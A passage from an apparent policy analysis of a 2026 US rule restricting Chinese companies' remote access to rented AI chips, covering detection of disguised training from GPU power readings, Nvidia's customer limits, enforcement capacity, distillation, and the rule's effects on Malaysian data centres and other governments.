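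Three tests used these differences. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine built-in counters, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second on nine models of Nvidia chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work and 680 of disguised training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) also used a probe on one H200, but compared its readings with earlier recordings of the work the operator had declared.

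| Test | Main result | Weakest result |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% accuracy, with 3.06% false positives | Detected 43–87% of training under the hardest disguises it had not seen before |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and non-AI work | Detected 48–88% of training under one unfamiliar disguise, or at least 98% with an extra test |
| Kimpson | Flagged at least 99.9% of training periods, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours | Could miss hidden training without any warning if the earlier recordings were incomplete or corrupted |

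False alarms would be a bigger problem in a real cloud. About 62 per cent of the runs in Rahman and Tajdari's data were training. If only 50 of a provider's 1,000 jobs were training, the same detector would correctly flag about 49 of them and wrongly flag about 29 of the other 950, so more than a third of its warnings would be false. Kimpson's single false alarm is too little evidence for a reliable rate, but if that rate held for every chip, 1,000 chips monitored separately would produce about 114 false alarms an hour. A practical system would have to combine the readings before alerting anyone.

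Large jobs may be easier to recognise, because chips training one model together exchange data in distinctive patterns. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training on servers with up to eight chips. In Gargiulo and Kulp's test, disguising training slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent. There is less evidence for whole data centres. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) develops a way to find a training run from an entire site's power draw, but tests it on simulated data.

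For the Remote Access Rule, the main limitation of power readings is that they do not identify the customer. The rule covers running finished models as well as training them, so even with a perfect training detector, an operator could not determine whether it needed a licence. The detector could show that a tenant who claimed only to run a chatbot was training a model, which would be a reason to ask more questions. To apply the rule's main exclusion, an operator also needs to distinguish recommender systems from language models, but the tests only distinguished training from other work.

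### Privacy, attestation and location

Cloud customers object that monitoring could expose trade secrets or personal data. Rahman and Tajdari reply that their counters measure only the physical effects of computing and never access the customer's code, data or model weights. This answers the objection well for readings taken once a second, but less well for fast probes. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work in which researchers recovered the structure and weights of models from physical signals.

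Taking readings less often may be a reasonable compromise. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded the current 10 million times a second, but their detector worked almost as well when they cut the rate by a factor of 256, to about 39,000. An auditor could therefore collect much less detail, although nobody has shown that this rate is low enough to protect a customer's secrets.

Another objection is that a data centre has to give its supplier information about its customers, and the supplier may also sell to the data centre's competitors. An independent auditor could check the customers and tell the supplier only whether it found a restricted one, but BIS expects the supplier to be able to provide enough detail about the checks.

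It is also unclear who can be trusted to report the readings. A tenant controls only its own software, so it cannot easily alter what the operator measures. But the operator controls the whole machine and could send an auditor false readings or replay old ones. An operator that depends on Chinese tenants may itself have a reason to deceive the auditor.

Hardware-based attestation is meant to prevent this. The chip signs a statement with a built-in secret key, so an outsider can check which device and software produced the readings. Rahman and Tajdari say a reliable system would need protected counters, signed messages that nobody can replay, and proof that the monitoring program is genuine. They tested the detector but did not build these protections. An external probe does not rely on the operator's software, but the auditor needs physical access to the site and would probably have to monitor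 it continuously.

Chip location checks use a similar signature. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets the reply within 2 milliseconds, the chip is no more than about 200 kilometres away. It could be in southern Malaysia but not in China. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional software that could help customers locate their chips. These checks help against smuggling, but a chip that engineers in Shanghai use remotely would pass, because it is where its owner says it is.

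### Nvidia's 50 per cent policy

Nvidia reportedly began limiting its customers' Chinese business before BIS announced the rule. On 3 November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told data centre operators to sell at least 51 per cent of their services to non-Chinese customers. Nvidia staff gave the instruction verbally, and it applied worldwide but only to new contracts, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026).

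Two weeks later CNBC reported a slightly different version, in which Nvidia would not sell chips to customers that rented more than half of their GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI) to Chinese companies. CNBC relied on two people familiar with private communications, according to UA.News' *Nvidia restricts chip sales over China leasing*. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the first report and did not respond to CNBC about the second. It announced a new board committee on national security and export controls, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*.

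Nvidia's policy resembles BIS's 50 per cent test under the 2023 rule, but Nvidia counts all of an operator's Chinese customers together, while BIS looks at one company's share of a single data centre. The table assumes that Nvidia counts chips across all of an operator's sites, as CNBC's wording suggests.

| Operator's H100s | Rented to Chinese companies | Would Nvidia refuse to sell? | Does one company use more than half of a site? |
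|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 at one site | 2,000 each to three unrelated companies | Yes, 60% in total | No |
| 10,000 spread equally over five sites | 2,000 to one company, filling one site | No, 20% in total | Yes |
| 10,000 at one site | 4,000 to one company | No, 40% in total | No |

All three operators are well above the Remote Access Rule's threshold of 12 million aggregate TPP, so meeting Nvidia's condition does not remove the need for a licence.

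Some sellers soon went further. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) cites a CNBC report of 26 November that companies selling Nvidia chips had told cloud operators they would supply no chips if any of the capacity went to Chinese companies. A complete ban is easier to check than a percentage limit because the seller does not have to measure anyone's share, but the operator must still recognise which customers are Chinese.

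### Customers split among providers

An operator can measure only the computing power it supplies. If a customer rents from several unconnected providers, each one sees a modest order, and the total may be visible only to the customer. Rahman and Tajdari cite research arguing that authorities could detect a training run split in this way, but each provider would have to recognise training on its own chips, and somebody would have to compare the providers' records.

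Banks deal with a similar problem by reporting to a central authority. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 and suspicious patterns of smaller ones to the Treasury, so officials can connect accounts at different banks. The Remote Access Rule has no general equivalent. Suppliers must be able to show BIS a data centre's customer checks, but they do not routinely file lists of tenants. The monthly reports cover only certain shipments to American-owned recipients in five countries, so they would not show what one Chinese company rents worldwide.

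Nvidia knows where it has sold a large share of the chips, but it does not know every company that rents them. BIS can best work out each customer's total, since it can ask suppliers for records and compare the names and owners in them. But it would need a consistent way to identify companies, because one customer could appear in different records as a Singapore subsidiary, a Malaysian company and a reseller's client.

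### How many data centres can BIS inspect?

BIS checks some exports by visiting the buyer abroad. It carried out just over 1,500 of these end-use checks in fiscal year 2023, covering all kinds of controlled goods. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported that BIS had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia, a region with many of the data centres that serve Chinese companies.

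Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, counted 1,136 large data centres belonging to the biggest cloud and internet companies at the end of 2024, with a little under half of their capacity outside the United States. The count leaves out specialist AI cloud companies such as Megaspeed, and many of the sites it includes hold mostly ordinary servers, so it is only a rough guide to how many places BIS might need to visit.

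The amount of rented computing also gives a rough idea of how many data centres would need visits. Dividing ChinaTalk's central estimate of 1,026,000 H100-equivalents by the 758 needed to cross the threshold gives about 1,350. The true number is probably much lower, since companies like Tencent rent tens of thousands of H100-equivalents at a time. But even 100 sites would be a lot of work for one officer, particularly if tenants change between visits.

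A visit also reveals less about renting than about smuggling. An officer can count the chips and compare their serial numbers with sales records, but needs the operator's accounts to find out who is using the chips. American officials generally cannot force a Malaysian company to open its accounts, although they can threaten to cut off its supply of new chips.

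## What does restricting rented computing gain, and what does it cost?

Customer checks and inspections are worthwhile only if Chinese developers lose computing power they can't easily replace. ChinaTalk's central estimate is that rented chips supply 36 per cent of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies. If the Remote Access Rule ended every rental and the companies found no replacement, they would keep a little under two-thirds of that computing power. The actual loss will be smaller, because the rule allows small rentals and recommender systems, BIS may grant some licences, and Chinese companies will look for other sources.

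### The case for restriction

Supporters in Congress mostly argue that the chip ban makes little sense if Chinese companies can rent the chips they may not buy. Mike Lawler, who sponsored the House version of the Remote Access Security Act, told Congress that cloud access gave China "a real tool to sidestep" export controls, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's statement *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, called the new rule an important step. Several Democrats, including Jasmine Crockett and Raja Krishnamoorthi, signed on to Lawler's bill.

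FDD Action, a lobbying organisation linked to the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, endorsed the bill in June. Its *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) argues that chip controls alone fall short because companies under Chinese state control have already trained and run models through cloud platforms. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes cloud access as the easiest route to computing power for companies that cannot import chips. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* gives an early example, in which the Chinese speech-recognition company iFlyTek, which was on an American blacklist, rented Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, through third parties.

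These arguments show that rentals undercut the ban, but they don't show how much harm rentals do. The Bureau of Industry and Security says models trained on such chips could support weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage, theft of algorithms and disinformation, among other things. It applies the rule to commercial developers because a general model can serve a shopping site and an army equally well. Blocking only military customers would not be enough, since a commercial developer could later sell its model to the army or publish the weights for anyone to download.

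But the Chinese army can also download models that American and European developers have published. Rented chips therefore add to its capability only if they let a Chinese developer train a better model than any the army could get without them, and there seems to be no public estimate of how much better such a model would be. The army is unlikely to run secret work on machines that a Malaysian company controls, so the military risk probably comes more from training general models abroad than from running them there.

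### The case for leaving rental open, or licensing it

The House passed Lawler's bill by a very large majority, which suggests that few American politicians want rentals to stay unrestricted. The clearest opponents of restrictions are the trade groups that opposed cloud controls in 2024. A more common position is that the government should supervise rentals and refuse only some of them. In their 2023 proposal for customer checks, Egan and Heim argued that regulating access to computing gives officials finer control than limiting chip purchases, because officials can set the quantity and suspend access at any time. By that reasoning, the United States is better off if a Chinese developer rents chips in Malaysia than if the developer owns the same chips in Shanghai.

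Another argument is that rentals keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Officials have usually made this argument about selling chips. In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended sales of a weaker Nvidia chip to China by saying the United States wanted Chinese developers to get hooked on American technology. The argument applies at least as well to rentals, because customers write their software for Nvidia's chips and have to keep paying to use them.

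Neil Shah of the research firm Counterpoint says restriction also helps Chinese chipmakers. He expects a "severe short-term compute bottleneck" for China's technology companies, but also a long-term push towards Chinese alternatives, according to Latiff and Kok in *US AI chip curbs threaten Southeast Asia data centre boom, shares slump*. Some investors seem to have agreed. On 17 November, Alibaba's shares fell 5 per cent and Tencent's 3 per cent, while SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, rose 7 per cent.

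The replies to these arguments vary in strength:

- **Dependence.** Beijing has already limited it by blocking imports of the H200. Demand for Chinese chips also probably exceeds what the factories can make, so more demand will not add much output at first. Over five or ten years this reply is weaker, because extra revenue can pay for new factories.
- **Visibility.** Rentals are visible only if somebody makes good checks, as the case of the developer with the hard drives showed.
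- **Cutting off access.** A customer keeps the models it has downloaded, so the threat works best against a company that needs chips continuously to serve its users.
- **Revenue.** Nvidia loses little if other customers want the same chips. A data centre in Johor is worse off, because chips can go to another country but a building and its power contract cannot.

The Remote Access Rule is already formally a licensing system, since BIS reviews applications case by case. It will come close to what supporters of licensing want if BIS approves ordinary commercial rentals with conditions, but it will work as a ban if BIS refuses nearly all of them. BIS's first decisions should show which is more likely.

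### Chinese chips and licensed H200s

Huawei is the most obvious alternative supplier. Measured by TPP, the Institute for Progress forecast for 2026 (62,000 to 160,000 B300s) comes to about 211,000 to 546,000 H100s. Set against ChinaTalk's central estimate of 1,026,000 rented H100-equivalents:

1,026,000 ÷ 546,000 ≈ 1.9 years

1,026,000 ÷ 211,000 ≈ 4.9 years

Huawei would therefore need about two to five years at its 2026 production rate to replace the rented chips, if all its output went to the companies that had lost them. Higher output at Huawei and chips from other Chinese makers would shorten that time. But Huawei has other customers, and Chinese developers have rarely used its chips for the initial training of large models.

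Forecasts of Chinese output also deserve some caution. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes how American officials repeatedly underestimated China's ability to get around technical limits. Developers made up for weaker chips by using more of them, which was inefficient but worked. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC, although American controls were meant to keep Chinese factories from getting past 14 or 16 nanometres. (A smaller number means a more advanced process.)

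Licensed H200s could fill the gap faster. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so about a million of them would match the estimated rented capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that these sales give China high-end chips it would not otherwise have and so help it to build better models. The sales also fit badly with the Remote Access Rule, because the United States can put pressure on a company that rents out chips in Malaysia but cannot switch off chips that are already in China. So far Beijing's import block has limited H200 sales more than American licensing has. If the loss of rentals led Beijing to lift the block, H200 sales would largely undo the effect of restricting rentals.

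### American data centres, small rentals and smuggling

Section 744.24 covers only "non-U.S. data centers", according to the law firm Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), so a Chinese developer could move a training job from Johor to Texas. American companies would earn the revenue, but the developer would get the same computing power.

Such a move has practical limits. Some sellers of Nvidia chips reportedly refuse to supply cloud operators that rent any capacity to Chinese companies. An American operator could also expect attention from Congress. A Chinese developer may not want to keep its data and unfinished models where an American court can order a search.

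Small rentals are open to anyone who can find enough landlords. Suppose each of Malaysia's 117 approved data centre projects rented 757 H100s to restricted companies, the most that fits under the threshold, and none of the sites were linked:

117 × 757 = 88,569 H100s

That is about 9 per cent of the estimated rented capacity. These chips could serve many users but would be of little use for a single large training run. The real figure would be much lower, because this one counts every project as finished, equipped with suitable chips and open to such customers.

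Smuggling may also increase. National Law Review points out that when renting out chips seemed lawful, there was less reason to divert them into China. The rule removes that lawful option, which probably raises the price smugglers can charge. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that B300s were recently found in a data centre that China Telecom uses. Whenever smuggled chips replace a rental, the United States is worse off than before, because nobody keeps a record of those chips that Americans can read, and there is no account to close.

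### Learning from another company's model

A developer can also save computing power by copying what another developer's model has learned. In this process, called distillation, the developer sends large numbers of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. American developers object when competitors distill their models without permission.

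In February 2026, OpenAI told the House committee on China that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was still trying to free-ride on American models in this way. That month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Outsiders cannot check these figures. Both American companies compete with the ones they accused, and Anthropic also supports chip controls.

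A rough calculation shows how little computing the copying itself needs. The number of operations in training is about six times the number of weights the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word) times the number of tokens. Suppose each exchange yields 1,000 tokens, for a total of 16 billion, and the model uses 30 billion weights per token:

6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (1.6 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 2.9 × 10²¹ operations

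A cluster of 757 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit rate would finish this in under three hours. Training the same model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens of ordinary text would take the cluster about 104 days. Distillation can therefore improve a model with little computing power, but the company needs a good model to start from.

The calculation gives only limited support to Anthropic's argument that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls because large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. Chips constrain a model's initial training, its later training by trial and error, and serving it to users, but they hardly constrain the step in which it learns from Claude's answers. A company could easily do that step below the rule's threshold.

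The Remote Access Rule does not cover the questions either, because someone who asks Claude a question is a customer of Anthropic but does not rent its chips. Anthropic would have to find the fraudulent accounts itself, with the same kinds of evidence that data centres use to identify tenants.

### The first effects in Malaysia

Malaysia has more at stake than most countries. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2 per cent of its approved investment in the first nine months of 2026, or 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) across 86 projects, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, says the country has 117 data centres with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, but CNA describes these as approved projects, so some may be unfinished.

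Investors reacted at once, and on 17 November two Malaysian companies that build data centre infrastructure, MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, lost nearly 20 per cent of their market value. Shares in YTL Power, an Nvidia partner, fell nearly 10 per cent that day. They fell another 10.4 per cent on 26 November, even though the main Malaysian share index rose, according to The Rakyat Post's *No Permit, No Chips* (2026). The second fall followed reports that Nvidia had told the server makers Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysian buyers. Regional cloud executives complained that American officials had set a deadline without explaining how to apply for a licence.

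The rule's effect on share prices cannot be separated from that of the Megaspeed scandal, which broke in the same weeks. On 24 November the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on its trade blacklist. Malaysia's investment authority then had to notify data centre operators not to host the seven companies, lease space to them or provide them with services. YTL also denied a New York Times report that it had helped move American chips to China.

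Money for new projects has become harder to raise. The data centre companies DayOne and Firmus Grid put their stock market listings on hold, and AirTrunk postponed a plan to raise $1.5 billion in Singapore. A banker in Kuala Lumpur told The Straits Times that his bank had stopped making new deals and expected three to six months of uncertainty. A former data centre manager in Shanghai thought that up to half of the capacity that customers had signed for in Southeast Asia might never be built. If he is right, some operators in Malaysia will owe money for electricity they never use, because data centres there must now pay for all the power they have contracted.

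Local officials are less worried. Lee Ting Han, who is responsible for investment in Johor, expects some delays but no widespread cancellations. The effect largely depends on which chips the Chinese tenants use. Industry and government sources estimate that ByteDance leases about 90 per cent of Johor's computing capacity, but a source familiar with DayOne said that TikTok used DayOne's sites for ordinary processors, not AI chips. Section 744.24 does not cover ordinary processors, so ByteDance could remain a large tenant in Johor without a licence.

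Johari told operators to follow the American rules or leave, and said clear rules would help investors. Washington had given him good reason to cooperate. Besides import restrictions and blacklisting, the rule's preamble threatens to downgrade the export control status of countries that tolerate evasion.

### Responses from other governments

Singapore's government said it did not condone companies using their links to the country to get around other countries' export controls, and that it was asking American officials how the rule would work. Singapore may lose less from limits on shipments than from checks on companies based there. In February 2025 the government said that 22 per cent of Nvidia's sales were billed in Singapore but only 1 per cent physically arrived there.

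Indonesia and Thailand appear to have said less in public. Indonesia already lost business when Moonshot withdrew from its contract there. Thailand had 42 data centres in February 2026, with about 750 billion baht ($22.6 billion) of investment, so it also has reason to want quick licences.

According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips*, Brazil's government has not ruled out negotiating or challenging its place on the list, but the matter had caused little concern among officials. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, points out that the licence requirement could affect the federal government's plan to buy a supercomputer and the private data centres it supports through the Redata scheme. An American licensing office would then have a say in a Brazilian public purchase unconnected with China.

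The rule also causes problems for some U.S. partners that nobody accuses of helping Chinese customers rent computing power. According to Holland & Knight, Israeli designers of advanced chips face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them, because BIS tightened its checks on chip designers at the same time.

China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion, and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Both ministries said the rule went against what the two presidents had agreed. On the day of the announcement, President Trump was leaving for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping. He suggested that Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. Beijing had not named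 a specific countermeasure by then, but its 2025 controls on rare earths had shown that it could disrupt American manufacturers.

### What would show that the restriction works?

A fall in rentals would show only that data centres were complying. The rule is meant to limit what Chinese developers can train and run, and that effect will take longer to appear.

| What to measure | Sign that the rule is working | When to look |
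|---|---|---|
| Rentals abroad | Operators close or shrink large Chinese accounts, and the customers do not reappear under other names | From February 2027, when the 90 days end, to the end of that year |
| Price of computing in China | Prices for renting chips and buying smuggled servers rise faster than prices elsewhere | Within about six months |
| Substitutes | Chinese chips, H200 imports, smuggling and rentals in the United States replace only part of the loss | 2027 to 2030 |
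| Training | New Chinese models use less computing than earlier growth would suggest | From late 2027 |

Chinese models released in early 2027 will be weak evidence of the rule's effect, because their developers probably trained them partly on chips they rented before it took effect. Later models will reflect many other changes, including better training methods, distillation and new Chinese factories. Simply comparing Chinese and American models would therefore be misleading.

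It would be better to compare Chinese developers that rented heavily abroad with those that mostly used chips at home:

Effect of the rule ≈ change in training computing for heavy renters − change for other Chinese developers

If the heavy renters fell behind in 2027 and 2028, that would be fairly good evidence that the rule had worked. If both groups kept growing at the same pace, that would suggest that substitutes had made up for the lost computing power. This method could underestimate the effect, because companies that lose their rented chips will compete for chips in China, raising costs for everyone else. It also needs reliable figures on who rented what, which ChinaTalk and King had to estimate from press reports.

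The restrictions may only cause a delay of some months, as many obstacles did for Iraq's centrifuge engineers. Whether that delay is worth the cost to Malaysia and others depends on how the United States uses the time and how soon Chinese chipmakers catch up. BIS could make the result much easier to judge by publishing how many licences it grants under section 744.24 and how much computing power they cover.
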